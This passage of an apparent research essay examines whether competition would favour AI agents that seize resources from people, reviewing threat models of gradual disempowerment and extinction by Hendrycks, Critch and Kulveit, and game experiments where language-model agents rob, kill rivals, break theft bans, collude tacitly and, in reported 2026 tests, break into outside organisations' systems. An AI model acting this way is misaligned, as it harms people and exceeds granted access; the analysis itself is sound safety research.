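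The selection argument is therefore weak for a dominant group of identical copies, although competition might have shaped the group's goals before it became dominant. Software can also check each copy against the original, so accidental changes should be much rarer than in animals. But Hendrycks expects many deliberate changes. He argues that once AIs design their own successors, the systems with the fewest constraints will improve fastest and drift furthest from what their makers intended, perhaps over many generations in a few minutes. However, an agent that wants to spare people also has a reason to ensure that its successors do too.

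### Do the agents' motives matter?

Economists made a similar argument about companies long before anyone applied it to AI. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, pointed out that companies can't know in advance which decisions will make the most money. Those that make a profit survive, whether they planned well or were lucky. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, only one of which had petrol stations. An economist who knew which road had petrol could predict where there would still be traffic, even though no traveller had made a sensible choice.

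One of Alchian's examples is close to the situation of people competing with AI. Suppose wages rise and no manager responds by changing the number of workers he employs. Companies that already used more machines and fewer workers now have lower costs than the others, so they are more likely to survive. If they began with half of the industry's capital and grew by 5 per cent a year while the others shrank by 5 per cent, they would have 73 per cent after ten years. The industry would have moved from workers to machines even though no manager decided to replace anyone.

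Alchian stressed that survival depends on doing better than actual competitors, not on being perfect. A restrained agent can therefore last if it is better than its rivals at something else. If it leaves 5 per cent of its resources to people but gets 10 per cent more growth than its rivals from each unit of the rest, it will grow 4.5 per cent faster than they do. It loses this advantage if rivals copy its methods but not its restraint, and Alchian thought imitation was one of the main ways successful business practices spread.

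The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the selection argument to future minds in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He worried that competition could remove much of what makes life worth living. If play, leisure and perhaps even consciousness make a mind less productive, minds that lack them could take over. He thought preventing this might require a "singleton", a single power at the top of the world's political order, strong enough to control how such minds evolved. A dominant group of AI agents might itself become a singleton, but that would help people only if the group wanted to protect them.

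### Which AIs would companies choose?

In Hendrycks's account, companies and armies do much of the selecting among AIs at first. They hand work to AIs because AIs are cheaper and faster, then stop checking the results because checking slows them down. He compares an AI told never to break the law with one told not to get caught. The second can also break the law when doing so is profitable and unlikely to be detected, so it will usually do better.

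Good policing would reduce the advantage of an AI that is willing to break the law but might not reverse it, because that AI can still obey the law whenever it expects to be caught. A law-abiding AI comes out ahead only if its rival misjudges the risks, or if customers and partners can tell the two apart and prefer the law-abiding one.

People choosing which AIs to keep may also favor gentler ones. Wolves became dogs partly because people kept the animals they could live with, and a company has good reason to drop an AI that ignores instructions or steals from it. But Hendrycks warns that an AI can also spread by merely appearing useful. He adds that making a considerate AI doesn't solve the problem if other developers' less considerate AIs outcompete it. Once a dominant group of AIs decides for itself which agents to copy, human preferences affect the choice only if the group cares about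 them.

Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of selection outside biology. Internet Explorer lost users to better browsers, and Microsoft eventually replaced it with one built on the same technology as Google's Chrome. Chrome's success supports the view that better-adapted designs spread. But Microsoft had kept Internet Explorer going for years by making it hard to remove, which shows that a powerful owner can protect a weaker design for some time.

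### Could an economy stop serving people?

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how competition between companies might end in human extinction. In his story, software learns to manage staff, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction, property and power increasingly trade with each other, until they need nothing from outside. They sell people cheap goods, so courts that look for harm to consumers find none. By the time people realise that the companies are not acting in their interests, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies keep producing until too little farmland, drinking water or oxygen is left for people to survive.

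Critch retells the story with different details, such as software replacing engineers before managers, or banks automating themselves instead of being bypassed, but the ending doesn't change. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going, and it doesn't matter who walks in front. Similarly, if regulators shut down one company, another could do the same work. He recommends giving the agents strong preferences against harming people and reducing the competitive pressure.

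A company whose AI served its shareholders would not let them starve. Competition might force it to invest nearly everything for a while, but the story doesn't explain why it would never spend the proceeds on food. Perhaps directors who stop to check their AI's decisions fall behind those who don't, so directors gradually give up control. If each of 1,000 unchecked decisions left the owners with 99.9 per cent of their remaining influence, they would end up with about 37 per cent of what they started with. But AIs that served their owners would have a reason to warn them about this loss, and could help rival companies agree to slow down.

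In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues extend this concern to other systems people live under, such as government and culture. These systems serve people partly because they depend on people to work, buy things, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over those roles, people lose influence. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies instead of taxes on wages has less reason to worry about workers and more to lose by offending the companies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control this way through a series of small changes, without a sudden leap in AI's abilities or a hostile AI.

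This would start as displacement, but it could make expropriation easier later, because people with no influence over courts or armies can't rely on them to protect their property.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. An interruption could give people time to respond, but it wouldn't necessarily end the selection. If it cut the growth rate from 0.5 to 0.25, restrained agents that left people 30 per cent would still lose half their relative size every nine years. Companies that could already operate without people would keep expanding with the technology they had.

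### Does the disadvantage keep growing?

The halving formula assumes that restrained agents set aside the same share of their resources however rich they become. But someone who owns a farm doesn't need it to grow with the agents' economy. If the agents left people a fixed amount, such as the Earth as it is, the result would be very different.

Suppose restrained and unrestrained agents each start with 100 units. The restrained agents set aside 30 for people permanently and invest the other 70, which grows as fast as their rivals' investments. When investments have grown a thousandfold, the rivals have 100,000 units and the restrained agents have 70,030, including the 30 they set aside. They have fallen behind by about 30 per cent, and they will never fall further behind than that. In general,

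*restrained agents' eventual size ÷ rivals' size = 1 − share set aside at the start.*

At a growth rate of 0.5 per year, a 30 per cent disadvantage is the same as starting about nine months late, a delay that patient agents might hardly notice.

The disadvantage is much larger if people hold nearly everything at the start. If 99 per cent of all industry is on Earth and the restrained agents leave all of it alone, they end up with a hundredth as much as rivals of the same initial size that use it all. This could be fatal if the agents fight. Under the contest formula, with *m* at 3, a side with 70 units of arms against 100 wins about a quarter of the time, but a side with 1 unit against 100 wins about one time in a million.

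Restrained agents could try to avoid the disadvantage by using everything first and being generous later. An agent that wants to fill distant planets with parks can build factories there now and replace them with parks in a thousand years. Carrying that plan adds almost nothing to a spacecraft's load. The reachable universe is also finite, so a slightly faster rival has only a limited time to pull ahead.

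Postponing generosity doesn't work as well for people who are already alive, because they need to eat in the meantime. Agents could keep them alive on 1 per cent of all resources and give them more later. The agents' relative size would then take 139 years to halve at a growth rate of 0.5. But the agents would be taking most of what people now own, in return for a promise that people could not enforce.

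### Could the agents agree to stop competing?

Rivals could divide up the available resources and promise to respect one another's shares. Growing faster would then no longer help an agent to take over what belonged to others. An early settlement would be better for people than a late one. If restrained agents start with 90 per cent of all resources, leave 30 per cent of what they hold to people and grow at the rates in the first example, the outcome depends on when the agents settle:

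| Settlement after | Restrained agents' share | Share of all resources left to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 90% | 27% |
| 5 years | 81% | 24% |
| 10 years | 67% | 20% |
| 20 years | 31% | 9% |
| 30 years | 9% | 3% |

An agreement among agents may leave people out. In another of Critch's stories, three automated organisations cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. To avoid fighting, they divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors. Each then expands as fast as it can to prepare for a possible war, and people die out as they do in his other stories. The agreement prevents a fight over territory, but it reserves nothing for people and doesn't stop the race to build.

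The agents could also enforce rules on one another. If a restrained majority made every agent leave 30 per cent of its resources to people, the unrestrained agents would lose their advantage. But if the majority spent 2 per cent of its resources on policing and the others contributed nothing, its size relative to the others would still halve every 69 years. The majority could prevent this by making every agent contribute to the policing. Each restrained agent would also be tempted to leave enforcement to the rest, and if the majority waited 30 years to begin, it would have lost its majority by then.

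Hendrycks accepts that coordination could prevent the competition his argument depends on, but says it would need an unprecedented scale. Human governments would have to agree with one another, check that others were complying, and act against powerful companies. Agents that could check one another's promises might coordinate more easily, but the same ability would help them keep an agreement to divide up what people own.

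Agents that want resources for another purpose have a reason to agree not to race for them, because a race, like a war, wastes some of those resources. An agent whose only goal was to expand as fast as possible would gain much less from such a deal. The others would have to stop it by force, preferably while it was still small.

### Could customers or governments reward restraint?

A restrained company can keep up with its rivals if enough customers will pay more for its products. Suppose restraint costs a company 5 per cent of its revenue, and customers who value restraint will pay 20 per cent extra. The company recovers the loss if those customers account for a quarter of its normal sales, since 0.25 × 20 = 5. As AI agents buy more from each other, human customers make up a smaller part of the market. If people accounted for only a tenth of sales, they would have to pay 50 per cent extra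 to cover the same loss. At a hundredth of sales, they would have to pay six times the normal price.

Governments could give restrained companies tax breaks or contracts, or forbid the others to operate. But governments compete with each other too. In one of Critch's stories, countries with looser rules attract more automated companies and their economies boom. Stricter countries then have to relax their rules or lose influence. By the time some people ask their governments to shut the companies down, doing so would require a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

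## What do present AI agents do when they can either trade or take?

Researchers have begun putting AI agents into games that simulate small economies to see whether they trade, share or steal. The agents run on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. On each turn, a program sends the model a written description of the game and the agent's situation, and the model replies with an action. In nearly all these games the weaker party is another AI agent, not a person, and none of the agents is dominant in the real world.

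### Would agents rather rob or trade?

In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave nine agents 10 units of land and 2 units of food each. The agents ran on GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. Each day, an agent ate one unit of food and could farm, rob another agent, offer a trade or give something away. The victim of a robbery could fight back or submit permanently, letting the robber take what it wanted in return for protection from others.

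Over 85 runs, robbery made up an average of 39 per cent of actions and trade offers 13 per cent before one agent ruled the rest. Once every agent had submitted to a single ruler, robbery fell to 4 per cent and trade offers rose to 23 per cent, but no agent gave anything away in either period.

Dai and colleagues compare this with Thomas Hobbes's theory that people accept a ruler to escape constant war. But the rules pushed the agents towards a single ruler. Submission was permanent, and an agent that submitted brought its followers with it, so the number of independent agents could fall but never rise.

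The early robberies are also weak evidence of what agents prefer. The researchers told the agents to put their own interests first and to seek status, which they could gain by winning fights. The agents had little to gain from trade, because they all farmed equally well and none had a comparative advantage. They also weren't starving, since a day's farming on 10 units of land produced enough food for five days on average. Even a technical setting could completely change the outcome. When the researchers restricted the model to its most likely replies, the agents did nothing but rob and resist robbery.

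### Do agents attack when there is nothing to trade?

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no way to find more. Each agent used at least one unit per turn and died when it ran out. Each could give energy to the other, or kill it and take its energy. The rules did not penalize attacking, and the other agent had nothing to sell, so an agent that aimed only to survive longer would always have attacked.

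GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked. One of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave energy away in 83 per cent of trials.

The researchers then added one sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 per cent. Masumori and Ikegami think GPT-4o's drop suggests that its earlier attacks reflected a real survival instinct absorbed from human writing. But the drop fits at least as well with GPT-4o continuing whatever kind of story it is given. People have written many stories in which two starving survivors turn on each other, and the original instructions told the agents that they could "attack and kill".

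The samples also seem small. Every rate is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twelve. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), which studies games where an agent divides money with someone who cannot refuse, also notes that slight changes in wording can significantly alter an AI agent's decisions.

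Changing the agents' goal can matter just as much. In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026), five small models earned energy by answering exam questions and spent it on all the text they generated. When the researchers told the agents to maximise their own energy, none gave any away in the main experiment. When they told them to maximise the group's total, one agent spent 29 per cent of its turns on gifts. Nearly all the gifts went to the two largest models, which kept running out of energy.

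In another version, an agent could spend 10 units to make a job worthless to everyone. The agents did this only four times across all runs. That doesn't show they would refuse to steal, because sabotage hurt others without giving the saboteur any of their energy.

### Do stronger agents hold back when restraint pays?

Olson's settled bandit leaves people enough to go on producing because he wants to tax them again. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, ran a game that tests something similar. Four agents draw on a shared fund of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to a maximum of $120, but the fund collapses if they leave less than $12. In one version, three agents can take up to $30 each, and then a "king" can take as much of the rest as it likes. Each agent's score in a round is

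*score = money it took ÷ 3 + money left in the fund ÷ 4.*

Suppose the three subjects take $15 each, leaving $75. A king that takes all of it scores 25 and ends the game. If it takes only $15, it scores 5 + 15 = 20, and the remaining $60 grows back to $120. A king that did this for 11 rounds and took everything in the twelfth would score 245.

Few of the models managed this. The table shows how many of five runs lasted all 12 rounds for six of the eleven models Borah tested. The "boss" also moves last but can take only $30.

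| Model | Four equal agents | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Four GPT-5 agents with a king together scored only a fifth of what they scored as equals. In the GPT-4o and o3 runs that lasted, the king took little in the early rounds and a large share at the end. This serves the king's self-interest, and it matches the worry that agents will stop trading with people once they can foresee the last useful trade.

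The king's subjects ran on the same model and could also take too much, so the king was not always to blame for a collapse. The five runs are also less independent than they look, because Borah set each model to give its most likely reply every time. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that a strong AI will automatically be as patient as Thompson expects. GPT-5's results show that newer models did not always do better.

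In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), 20 agents running on GPT-5-mini could build industry and weapons and attack their neighbours, but they could not trade. The side with more weapons always won. An attacker with 8 weapons against a defender with 5 would lose 5 of its own and seize up to 3 units of industry. Attacks almost tripled when agents could see what their neighbours held, as we would expect if they were picking out weak targets. But these games also lasted longer, so the agents had more turns to attack.

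When the agents could announce their next attack, the average number of attacks rose from 303 to 334 per game, and the share of agents that survived fell from 65 to 35 per cent. But fewer games ended in ruin for every agent, because the survivors used up less of the shared environment.

### Do agents obey a ban on theft?

The most striking differences between models come from *Emergence World*, a simulated town that the AI startup Emergence AI ran in 2026. Each version had ten agents, who had to earn energy to stay alive. The rules banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the agents could still break them.

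| Model | Crimes | What happened to the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten survived |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All died within 7 days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | The town collapsed after about 4 days |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crimes were still rising after 15 days |
| A mixture of models | 352 | Seven died |

In *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, Angelo (2026) called Claude the safest model, but total crimes are a poor way to rank the others. Dividing the totals among the original ten agents gives about 4.6 crimes per agent per day for both Grok and Gemini, so Gemini's total is higher mainly because its town lasted longer. GPT-5-mini's agents committed few crimes, but they also did too little to keep themselves alive. Emergence AI published figures from one run of each town, though it reports that other runs followed the same broad pattern. It did not separate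 theft from other crimes.

Claude agents committed no crimes among themselves but turned to intimidation and theft in the mixed town. Emergence AI suggests that they learned this behaviour from the other agents. They may also have been responding to threats, or to an energy shortage that the others had caused. Whatever the cause, an agent's behaviour among its own copies doesn't reliably predict its behaviour among rivals, even before competition has had time to select the greediest agents.

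Theft does not always lead to open conflict. In *TerraLingua* (2026), two agents repeatedly stole energy from each other, then one recorded the thefts and went to look for resources elsewhere.

### Do people with weaker agents get worse terms?

Even when nobody can steal, a better bargainer may take most of the gains from trade. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI agents trading real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each told an AI agent what they wanted to buy and sell, and each agent received $100 to spend. The agents haggled for a week without consulting the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

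Anthropic also ran three copies of the market in which the deals were not carried out. In two of these, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so these differences are large. The same buyer agreed to pay $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

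People did not seem to notice when they had the weaker agent. They rated deals by the two models as almost equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

This is the best evidence here about bargaining between unequal parties, because Anthropic assigned the models at random and the owners actually wanted to sell the goods. It also fits the theory of comparative advantage, which does not determine how the two sides divide the gain. But the participants were colleagues who volunteered, and both agents in each deal worked for people. An agent buying a farmer's land for its own use might exploit a much larger advantage.

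Agents might also get better terms by not competing with each other. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes experiments in which AI agents with competing profit goals learned to divide a market without an explicit agreement, and says curbing this took strict enforcement. It adds that many such studies use only two agents and fixed rules, so they show little about a large economy.

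### Have agents taken anything outside a game?

In July 2026, agents taking part in an OpenAI security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that investigated the attack, concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

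These incidents are better evidence than the games in one respect, because the victims were real. They show that agents sometimes take access nobody granted them. They don't show that any agent wanted to deprive the owners of what they had, or would have refused to pay for access if given the option. But an agent can take something because it is useful for a task, without wanting the owner to lose it.

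### What experiment would tell us more?

None of these experiments separately varied the value of the weaker party's work, the value of its resources and the cost of force. Borah came closest by changing how much the strong agent could take. A better test would change all three and leave everything else the same. Suppose the weaker agent's work is worth 20 or 60 to the stronger one, its resources are worth 50 or 100, and seizing them costs 10 or 60. If seizure ends trade, the choice that pays better is:

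| Value of work | Value of resources | Force costs 10 | Force costs 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | Take | Trade |
| 20 | 100 | Take | Take |
| 60 | 50 | Trade | Trade |
| 60 | 100 | Take | Trade |

An agent that cared only about its own score would choose whichever option scored higher in the table, so one that traded even when taking scored higher would have some other reason for restraint, perhaps from its training. Researchers could also word the same choices differently, for example as a business decision or as a fight for survival. If the wording changed the results more than the scores did, the agents would probably be following a familiar story instead of weighing the gains.

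Such a test would need many more runs than most of these studies used. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of taking in each run could easily take in anywhere from one to five of six runs. Over 100 runs, its rate of taking would usually fall between 40 and 60 per cent. Testing all eight cases with two wordings, at 100 runs each, would require 1,600 runs per model.

Halfway through a game, researchers could also give the stronger agent a machine that does its partner's work more cheaply. If an agent that had been trading then seized its partner's land, its earlier restraint would have depended on needing its partner's work.
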